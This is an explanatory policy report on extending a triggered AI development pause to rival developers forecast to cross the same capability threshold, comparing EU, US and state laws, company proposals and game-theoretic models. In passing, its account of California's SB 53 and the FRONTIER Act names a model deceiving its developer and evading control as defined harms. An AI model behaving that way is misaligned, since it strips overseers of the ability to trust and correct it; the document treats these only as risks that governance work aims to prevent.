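# Extending an AI pause to developers forecast to reach the same threshold within months

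## Triggered pauses and the developers close behind

A triggered pause is a temporary halt on defined kinds of AI development work that begins when one developer turns out to have crossed a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack unaided, at which a law or a company's own policy requires extra safeguards or a halt. The leader is the developer that crossed first and so triggered the pause. When the pause begins, a rival a few months behind does not yet have a dangerous model, but it may be about to start the training run that will produce one. A regulator who wants the pause to hold has to decide whether to stop that run on the basis of a forecast.

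The question became practical in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and asked for the US government to have the power to halt advanced AI development temporarily. He said the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*, 2026).

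### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one about as capable as the best in existence, or better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build one. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then process that data for weeks or months. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge that still needs refining for any particular use. The report and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* both note that pre-training is often the stage that uses the most computing power and data.

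Post-training refines the model with methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. This stage takes a moderate amount of computing power and a great deal of labour, and developers alternate between it and testing until the model meets their specification. They then connect the model to tools and filters and deploy the system, either internally, for their own staff only, or externally, for customers or the public. Work continues after release, often as more fine-tuning, so a model can gain ability without repeating pre-training.

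A pause could apply at any of these points, and the choice matters more than it did a few years ago. According to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. A ban on new pre-training runs would stop the largest and most visible work, but it would not stop a developer that already had a strong base model from pushing it over the threshold with reinforcement learning. Extending the ban to post-training would close that route, but companies also use fine-tuning to maintain their products and make their models safer, so the regulator would have to distinguish permitted fine-tuning from banned fine-tuning. A ban on internal use would keep a company from using a new model to develop its successor. A ban on release alone is the easiest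 to check, because release is public, but the company would still have the finished model on its servers. The companies' own delays in 2026 came at several of these stages. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control* (2026) describes a postponed pre-training run and a 14-day wait before using new models in research at Anthropic, and a halt to training and evaluation at OpenAI.

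Followers can also catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it cannot by itself advance the state of the art, but it can bring a rival closer to the leader. How fast other developers move during a pause therefore depends partly on whether the leader's model stays available to the public.

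There is a good argument for intervening early. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a set amount of computing power but let people keep running existing models. According to the paper, never training a catastrophically dangerous model would be far less costly than containing one, which would require authorities to monitor what people run on their chips, down to small clusters. That reasoning concerns an international regime with no fixed end date, but it also applies to a pause of a few months, because a follower that finishes its training run during the pause leaves the regulator with a second dangerous model to contain.

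### Thresholds, and how one finding could halt everyone

AI companies set most of the thresholds in use today, and each company's thresholds apply only to its own models. Anthropic sets its thresholds in a document called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts, a model that reaches one of these levels needs tighter security and stricter limits on its release. A finding under one company's framework does not oblige its competitors to do anything.

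Regulators have mostly used computing power as a stand-in for capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate a run's computing power before it begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) relies on this for its "Compute Pause Button", a proposed worldwide system for preventing training runs beyond a critical amount of computing power. But computing power has become a less reliable indicator of what a model can do, because so much of the improvement now comes after pre-training. Capability itself is a better guide to danger, but nobody can measure it until there is a model to test, so applying a capability threshold to a run that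 has not begun requires a forecast.

The proposal that a dangerous capability found in one company's model should halt work at others dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* set out a five-step scheme. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. The other developers are notified and stop work on their own similar models. During the pause, the developer of the failed model contains it, works out why it failed and puts safeguards in place. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which might sensibly be higher than the danger threshold that started the pause.

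The halt covers training, deployment, access to similar models already on the market and the publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett include current and scheduled runs under training, along with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. This creates a conflict, because those two techniques are also among the ways they suggest making the failed model safe. They would let safety work continue with restricted data and computing power, and would limit how much capability it may add.

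They offer four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over whom:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, third parties or both | Nobody in particular; results are public | Nobody; there is only public pressure and whistleblowing | Each developer for itself |
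| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor that developers must hire by law | The regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

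Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version of the scheme to voluntary pausing. They consider the mutual auditor close to the best mix of desirable and achievable, and want legal requirements eventually. A developer can break a pausing contract and pay the penalty, and an agreement among competitors to stop work may breach antitrust law in the United States and the European Union. Legally required pausing is slower to bring about, since it needs legislation that companies will lobby to weaken, but it is the only version that can bind a company that has not agreed to pause. That matters a lot when the company is just behind the leader, because it has the most to gain from continuing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

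Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme has a trigger, which answers an old objection to pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones then available. A pause that waits for a dangerous model gives researchers something worth studying, an advantage Alaga and Schuett had claimed for their scheme three years earlier. They also admitted that they had no empirical evidence for any of its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but supports limits on its speed.

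### The coverage problem

A fast follower is a developer that is still below the threshold but likely to reach it within months. Its lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower reaching it. If a pause applies only to models that have already crossed the threshold, the fast follower can keep training and will soon have a model like the leader's. The proposed remedy is forward-looking coverage, a rule that binds a developer based on what its next model is likely to do, regardless of what its current model can do.

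The pause Alaga and Schuett propose would also cover developers with "similar" models. They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity, but leave the choice of measure and the cut-off to later research. An auditor could at least try to compare two finished models, but when a model hasn't been trained yet, the regulator can only compare plans.

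A rule might restrict an existing model, a training run under way, or a planned run that the developer has scheduled or funded but not begun. An auditor can test an existing model directly. During a run, the auditor can test intermediate versions, though a half-trained model may pass and then gain the dangerous ability in post-training. A planned run is the hardest to justify stopping because there is nothing to test, and the regulator has only chip orders, budgets, schedules and the company's past record to go on. It is probably also the cheapest to stop. Stopping a half-finished run wastes money the developer has already spent, whereas a developer that has warning can give the chips to other projects. Alaga and Schuett cite earlier advice that companies should plan for this and avoid promising release dates.

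In a hypothetical example, Developer A has crossed a threshold. B is 4 months behind, C is 8 and D is 12, assuming none of them stops. The regulator orders a 6-month pause.

If the order covers only models that have crossed the threshold, it binds A alone. B crosses in month 4, two months before the pause ends. The regulator can extend the order to B then, but B's model already exists, its staff may have been using it, and someone could steal it. If the order covers B's planned run from the first day, the best case for the regulator is that B makes no progress during the pause and crosses in month 10. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who keep improving their methods during a pause could make a sudden leap when it ends, in which case B would cross before month 10.

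C is a harder case because it crosses in month 8, after the pause has lapsed, but the run that takes it over the threshold may well start during the pause. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months, and post-training comes after it. The regulator has to choose a forecast horizon, which is how far ahead it looks when deciding which developers to cover. A 6-month horizon covers only B, while a 12-month horizon also holds back C and D, which would not have crossed during the pause anyway.

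Who gains from a pause also depends on which developers it covers. If the pause binds only A, B can catch up, but if it binds everyone equally, A keeps its 4-month lead. Alaga and Schuett noted that developers who are behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and that developers who are ahead might trigger one dishonestly to hold back their competitors.

So far the lags have been treated as known, but a real regulator would have only estimates of them. With a 6-month horizon, it could make two kinds of mistake. Wrongful inclusion is covering a developer that would not have crossed the threshold within the horizon. If the regulator estimates C's lag at 5 months when it is really 8, and halts C's planned run, C loses months of work on a model that would have stayed below the threshold for the whole pause. Wrongful omission is leaving out a developer that does cross within the horizon.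 If the regulator estimates B's lag at 7 months when it is really 4, and leaves B out, the public bears the risk. The regulator covers a developer when its forecast chance of crossing is above a probability cutoff. For a given quality of forecast, lowering the cutoff reduces wrongful omissions but increases wrongful inclusions, and raising it does the reverse.

Wrongly leaving out B is also easier to discover than wrongly halting C. A test of B's new model will reveal the first mistake in month 4, but the second may never be proven, because the run that would have shown it did not take place.

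## What current laws and bills say about planned training runs

A regulator can make either mistake only if the law lets it act on a run that has not begun. Three powers could allow this. Under a power of notice, developers must tell the government about planned training runs. Under a power of prior assessment, a developer must examine a run's dangers, or let an outsider examine them, before starting it. Under a power of prohibition, the government can forbid the run. A regulator with only the power of notice could list the fast followers but not hold them back, and one with only the power of prohibition might not hear of a run in time to forbid it.

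As of early December 2026, the European Union requires developers to give notice of planned training runs, and California's law comes close to requiring it but does not. Only bills in the United States and proposals from AI companies would require assessment before a run or prohibit planned runs.

### Notice of a planned run

Article 52 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest duty to report planned training runs. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies usually know the size of a run before they start it, so the duty can apply before training begins.

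The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 tell companies to estimate the total operations a large pre-training run will use before starting it. One method multiplies the number of chips by the time they will run, by each chip's peak speed, and by the average share of that peak the chips achieve. A hypothetical run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and working at 35% of peak for 90 days, would use about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations and pass the EU threshold on its fourth day. The duty to notify begins when the company knows the run will pass the threshold, so the notice should normally arrive before the run starts. If the duty applied only to completed operations, the company could wait until about day 17 to report.

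Article 52 notices under the EU AI Act tell the Commission how large a training run is. Every serious attempt at a frontier model exceeds 10²⁵ operations, so the notices won't show which company is about to cross a capability threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute thresholds as a filter that leads to further scrutiny, and Article 52 works well enough for that purpose. The Act regulates companies that put models on the EU market, so a model built only for a company's own staff could fall outside it. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but the Act gives it no power to forbid a company from training one.

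In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have covered plans further ahead. Companies would have had to report quarterly on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters, including activity planned within the next six months. A fixed window like this suits a pause that covers developers forecast to reach the threshold better than the EU's wording does, because every developer reports on the same period.

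The rule would also have revealed some runs that cross the threshold beyond a 6-month forecast horizon. In the example of Developers A to D, C crosses the threshold in month 8. If C's run starts in month 4, C would have had to report it at the start of the pause. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the rule soon after returning to office. The bureau had not finalised the rule by then, and it never took effect.

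California's SB 53, which is in force, counts a developer's planned computing use only once training has started. The text on the legal database Counsel Stack defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, for which the person "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations. Because intended use counts, the company doing the hypothetical run above would become a frontier developer on the first day of training, rather than after about 33 days, when the run would pass 10²⁶ operations. A company that has ordered chips and scheduled its first such run is not yet a frontier developer.

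Most fast followers would be frontier developers already because of models they trained earlier. That status does not oblige them to disclose their next run. The four kinds of critical safety incident in the statute are all events that have happened:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
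- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 avoids one problem from the previous section by counting the computing power used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A follower therefore can't stay under the threshold by starting from an existing base model and counting only the new work.

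New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar state laws. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 depended more on past training than California's law does. It covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training, so it would not have covered a company about to train its first.

The bill in Congress with the most developed scheme is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated training of" a model above 10²⁶ operations. The summary has no equivalent of California's "intends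 to use", so a company could argue that it has no obligations until the run passes the threshold.

Heavier duties depend on a developer's past revenue and its development spending over the preceding 36 months. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of that spending, would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a licensed auditor with access to its records at any time. The auditor would almost certainly learn about the next training run, but according to the summary, it would have to alert the government only if it judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei has similarly proposed that all frontier companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. He compares this to bank supervision,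 in which the regulator's staff work alongside the bank's.

### Assessment before training begins

That idea is one of five principles for federal law in Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026. The others are mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing by government agencies or licensed third parties, a waiting period before a strong model may help build its successor, and a power to set the pace of frontier development. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would apply them to companies developing AI at or near the frontier. The word "near" matters because fast followers are near the frontier by definition.

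Most existing safety rules for AI companies take effect when a model is released, but Amodei's first principle would require an assessment much earlier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a duty to evaluate alignment (whether the model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions), monitoring and security each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. These evaluations don't require a finished model. Before a run begins, a company can check whether thieves could reach the weights, whether staff will be able to see what the model does, and whether the company's methods for shaping behaviour worked on the last model, but it can't test whether the new model will be able to carry out a cyberattack.

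Accounts differ on when the assessment is due. Mynavi News and Diario TI place it at the start of training, while UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) places it before each new training run. A bill would have to specify the deadline. If a company could file on the first day of training, it would lose no time, and the regulator would receive the assessment only after training had begun. Requiring it 60 days before training would give the regulator two months to read it and object.

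A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, call for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Capability would rise in tiers, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

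OpenAI suggests using perplexity as a yardstick, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the correct next pieces probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). Lower is better. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, while one that always gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5.

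A perplexity limit makes a training run easier to supervise. Pre-training directly improves the prediction that perplexity measures, so a developer can track the figure weekly and stop before the model reaches a threshold. But perplexity gives little warning of abilities the model gains after pre-training. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A follower could stay just above the perplexity limit and then gain the dangerous ability in post-training.

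Altman and Brockman's proposal relies on agreement among the companies. They do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei's version would be law. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals do the same. That complaint is a fairly good argument for a legal duty of notice, though the company does not ask for one.

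Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would continuously judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and mitigations keep risk acceptable, which the bill's summary defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. Auditors might examine preparations for a new run as part of this work, but no run would have to wait for their approval. A follower below the bill's spending threshold would have no such auditor.

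### Forbidding a run

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would first need to find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the summary defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

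The wording leaves unclear whether the Secretary could use this power against a fast follower's planned run. "Impending" helps the government because it need not wait for the danger to arrive. But the word describes the risk, and the risk has to come from a frontier model, which the summary defines as one "trained using more than 10²⁶ operations". A planned model has not been trained at all. A government lawyer could reply that a power over "development" would have little effect if it began only when training ended, and that the leader's result shows what the follower's run is about to produce.

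The reply is reasonable for a run that is well under way but weak for one that has only been budgeted. The company could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal court in Washington. Section 8 would most likely end up covering finished models and perhaps advanced runs, but not planned ones.

The time limits are also a problem because, in the running example, A's restrictions would be close to expiring when B crossed the threshold in month 4. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, so the two in sequence would last at most 135 days, or about four and a half months, unless renewed on a fresh finding. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so if it doesn't extend to planned runs, no other agency could step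 in on the same grounds.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that Congress give the government legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, but it did not recommend any power over training. The deployment power would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

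In the autumn, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a power in the draft to stop a model's release or use if the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the FRONTIER Act's scale. Only the Commerce Department could use this power, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington.

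Critics thought the bar was far too high. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected their reactions. The lawyer Nathan Calvin, who read the draft as covering development too, objected that the head of the agency would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The requirement about alternatives is close to impossible to meet for a planned run, because the government could nearly always wait, test the finished model and then act.

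Another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, agreed that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but defended that choice, arguing that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. That worry would be greater for planned runs, because the company would have no test results to rebut the accusation.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A planned or newly finished model could not meet the revenue test. *Senate AI bill would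 let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies.

Amodei's essay of 30 November went well beyond his company's draft. Diario TI and Mynavi News report that under the essay's second principle, regulators could block a model's training, as well as its release or internal use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk. Because that principle is about testing, it applies more easily to a model that already exists in some form than to one that is only planned.

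His fifth principle is more relevant to planned runs. He describes two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. The law could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. He prefers the thresholds and would have a qualified government agency set them, but he proposes no values.

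A regulator can apply a compute limit to a planned run with the same multiplication that the EU guidelines use. Amodei's preferred method needs a forecast of what the model will be able to do, but the reports of his essay describe no way of making one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. That definition also includes no way of forecasting whether a planned run will reach the level.

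Amodei's fourth principle is a waiting period that does not depend on a forecast. A company that had trained a substantially more capable model could not use that model to advance its next frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself. The rule would affect a planned run by denying the company its best tool for preparing one, but it would not restrict a fast follower until that company had made a similar advance of its own.

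The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the only bill here that plainly forbids planned runs. It would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to a summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that companies would then need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and that chartered companies would have to give regulators access to their systems, premises and employees.

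According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would define "advanced", with a threshold that could change as the technology did. If the threshold were based on computing power, the ban would be easy to apply to a planned training run. If the Secretary chose capability instead, the charter office would have to make the same forecasts as Amodei's agency for every applicant.

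An older Senate bill by Josh Hawley, S. 2938 of 2025, explicitly refers to a forecast. It would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would also draw up options for government control, including possible nationalisation, "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". Only this planning depends on that likelihood. The Secretary of Energy would send recommendations to Congress, and no company would have to stop anything until Congress passed another law.

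Without a new statute, a president who wanted to stop a planned training run would have to interpret an existing one broadly. An unsigned reader comment on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that no existing statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs, which leaves the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court recently read the emergency act narrowly in a case about tariffs. The comment only sketches its legal argument, but the 2024 reporting rule is consistent with it, since that rule used the Defense Production Act only to collect information.

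Some of this may soon change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. Trahan has circulated a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, and Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Republicans hold the White House.

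### When a rival crosses first

The table sets the main texts against the three powers.

| Text | Notice of a planned run | Assessment before it starts | Power to forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes, if the company expects to pass 10²⁵ operations | No | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No; status begins when training does | No | No |
| US reporting rule of 2024 (never took effect) | Yes, six months ahead | No | No |
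| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Only through auditors of the largest developers | Continuous audit, with no approval of each run | Probably not |
| Anthropic's draft bill (private draft) | No | No | Hardly; a judge must order it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | No | No | No |
| Amodei's five principles (proposal) | Through embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes, above capability thresholds without matching safety |
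| OpenAI's tiers (proposal) | No | Yes, by agreement | Nobody named to enforce it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (House bill) | Through charters and full access | Yes | Yes |

No text in the table would bind a developer because a rival had crossed a threshold, and none adopts Alaga and Schuett's idea that one failed test should stop similar work everywhere. Under the FRONTIER Act, a finding about A's model would restrict only A. To restrict B, the Secretary would need a second finding about one of B's models, and B has no model that presents the danger until month 4. A's result would be useful evidence that the ability is within reach at a certain scale, but the Secretary would still have to prove that B was about to reach it.

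The Sanders and Casar bill would stop everyone who does advanced work, whether or not anyone has crossed a threshold, so it needs no forecast of who will cross next. But it would also halt companies that are years behind if the Secretary's definition of "advanced" included them.

Under Amodei's fifth principle, each company would face the same test, which compares its capabilities with its safeguards. If company A crossed the threshold with poor safeguards, the regulator could stop it. Company B could continue its planned run if its safeguards were good enough, and could overtake A while A fixed its safeguards. A pause that also covered developers forecast to reach the threshold within months would stop both. Which rule is better depends partly on how far the regulator trusts B's safeguards before seeing the model they are meant to contain.

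## What a pause achieves if only the leading developer stops

Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, only A in the running example would have to stop, while B, C and D, which are 4, 8 and 12 months behind, carried on. We assume for now that every developer progresses at the same speed whatever the others do. The regulator can't undo A's model, but it can delay a better one. The table gives that delay as the number of months the best model stays at the level A reached on the first day.

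| Length of pause | Who stops | Next developer to reach A's level | Delay gained | A's position when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | A | B, in month 4 | 4 months | 2 months behind B |
| 6 months | A and B | C, in month 8 | 6 months | 2 months ahead of C |
| 12 months | A and B | C, in month 8 | 8 months | 4 months behind C |
| 12 months | A, B and C | D, in month 12 | 12 months | Level with D |

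If the leading developer, A, stops alone for 6 months, the pause delays progress beyond A's level by only 4 months, because B reaches that level in month 4 and keeps going. A also loses its lead. Stopping B as well secures the full 6 months of delay. If the regulator then extends the pause to 12 months, C also has to stop, because it would otherwise reach A's level in month 8 and the last 4 months would add no delay.

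The delay in reaching the threshold is generally the length of the pause or the nearest uncovered rival's lag behind the leader, whichever is shorter. To get the full delay, a regulator must cover every developer whose lag is shorter than the pause, so it must forecast at least as far ahead as the pause lasts.

The horizon also needs a margin for error because lags are estimates. If the regulator's estimates can be off by up to 3 months either way, a developer it estimates to be 8 months behind may be only 5 months behind, so a 6-month pause needs a 9-month horizon. If the order takes a month to issue, the pause ends in month 7, and the horizon, counted from the finding about A, grows to 10 months.

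The margin can stop developers unnecessarily. A 9-month horizon covers B even if the regulator wrongly estimates that B is 7 months behind, but it also stops C, and stopping C adds nothing to a 6-month pause if C really is 8 months behind. The probability cutoff sets how likely a crossing must be before the regulator may stop C, and choosing it is mainly a question of fairness.

Frequent reviews would allow a shorter horizon. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that when a company's model may reach the highest risk level before its next tests, the company should add safeguards in advance or stop developing it. The horizon in that rule is the time until the next test, and a regulator could treat rivals the same way. If it reviewed them every 2 months and allowed for a 3-month error, it would need to look only 5 months ahead. It would let B continue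 on the first day, when it estimated B's lag at 7 months, and stop B in month 2, when it estimated B was 5 months away. But B would actually be only 2 months away by then, with its run probably well under way. The regulator would avoid stopping C needlessly, but B would be much closer to the threshold when the pause ended.

### When followers depend on the leader

The follower may slow down once the leader stops. If it has been distilling the leader's models or using the leader's methods, it will have less to learn from during the pause. The AI Futures Project puts the raw US lead over China at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

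Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model around that estimate, with a leading country and a following one. Each month, the follower advances by a fixed amount, a, through its own research and closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months. The follower learns less as the gap shrinks, so it closes the last part of the gap most slowly.

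The formula is easier to apply using u = δG/a, the ratio of the progress the follower gets from the leader to the progress it makes itself at the moment of the halt. The time the follower needs to catch up is its ordinary lag multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u. If half of B's progress comes from A, then u is 1 and B's 4-month lag becomes about 5.5 months. If four-fifths comes from A, u is 4 and B needs about 8 months. For a 6-month pause, the break-even share is about 58%. If B gets more than that share of its progress from A, A can stop alone and the world still gains the full 6 months.

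Nobody has measured how much of B's progress comes from A. Gan chose the model's settings so that a follower 6 months behind would take 12 months to catch up, which implies that 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Gan says explicitly that this figure is implied by the model, not observed. The 12 months is the AI Futures Project's judgment about China, and it probably doesn't apply to an American rival with as many chips as A. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader closes a 6-month lag in only 4.4 months, because it researches as fast as the leader did and also learns from the leader. On that assumption, B could cross the threshold before month 4. A regulator therefore needs to forecast when B would cross if A had stopped, which can't be read directly from past lags.

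The regulator can also limit what a follower learns from the leader, which lengthens the catch-up time in Gan's model. If B got four-fifths of its progress from A and then lost all access to A's work, it would need 20 months to catch up instead of 8. The 20-month figure is an upper limit because nobody can recall methods that A has already published. Even so, it suggests that withdrawing A's model from public use may do more than halting a follower that depends on it.

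A leader might slow down without stopping. Gan finds that, in the calibrated model, the leader stays ahead if it spends about 0.86% of its computing power on research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it spends 0.5% on research and a quarter on safety, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months.

Gan also estimates the probability of catastrophe, which is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%, and the same pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%. Including the follower reduces the risk very little as long as the follower can't catch up during the pause. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists. If the follower's program stays dangerous until it finishes too, even a 24-month pause by both leaves the probability at 79%, compared with 7% under the original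 assumption.

The table may also overstate how much a pause delays later models, because companies keep installing chips during it. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every 6 months, which doubles the speed of research every year. By Gan's equations, a 6-month halt at the start of an 18-month path to superhuman AI delays its end by only about 2.4 months. The AI Futures Project also worries that a large stock of idle chips could make progress very fast once an international pause agreement breaks down.

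### Whether a leader would stop without its rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of why a leader cuts corners on safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. All the teams have the same "enmity" e towards one another, which is 0 if they don't mind a rival winning and 1 if they think a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

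When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.25 and maximum enmity (e = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.25, accepting a 75% chance of disaster. If the enmity is half as strong, it chooses 0.5.

This model doesn't include time or an option to pause, so it can't be used to work out how long a pause should last. It does show why the nearest rival matters so much. If the regulator takes B out of the race, A's safety depends on its lead over C, which is larger. If the regulator imposes the same safety level on every team, the most capable team still wins and nobody gains from neglecting safety, so the race to the bottom ends. A rule that binds only some teams weakens that race without ending it.

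Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is awkward for a regulator that keeps a list of developers close to the threshold. It could keep the list secret, but A and C could infer from an order against B that the regulator thinks B is close. B can't respond by racing during a pause, so the information would do most of its harm when the pause ended.

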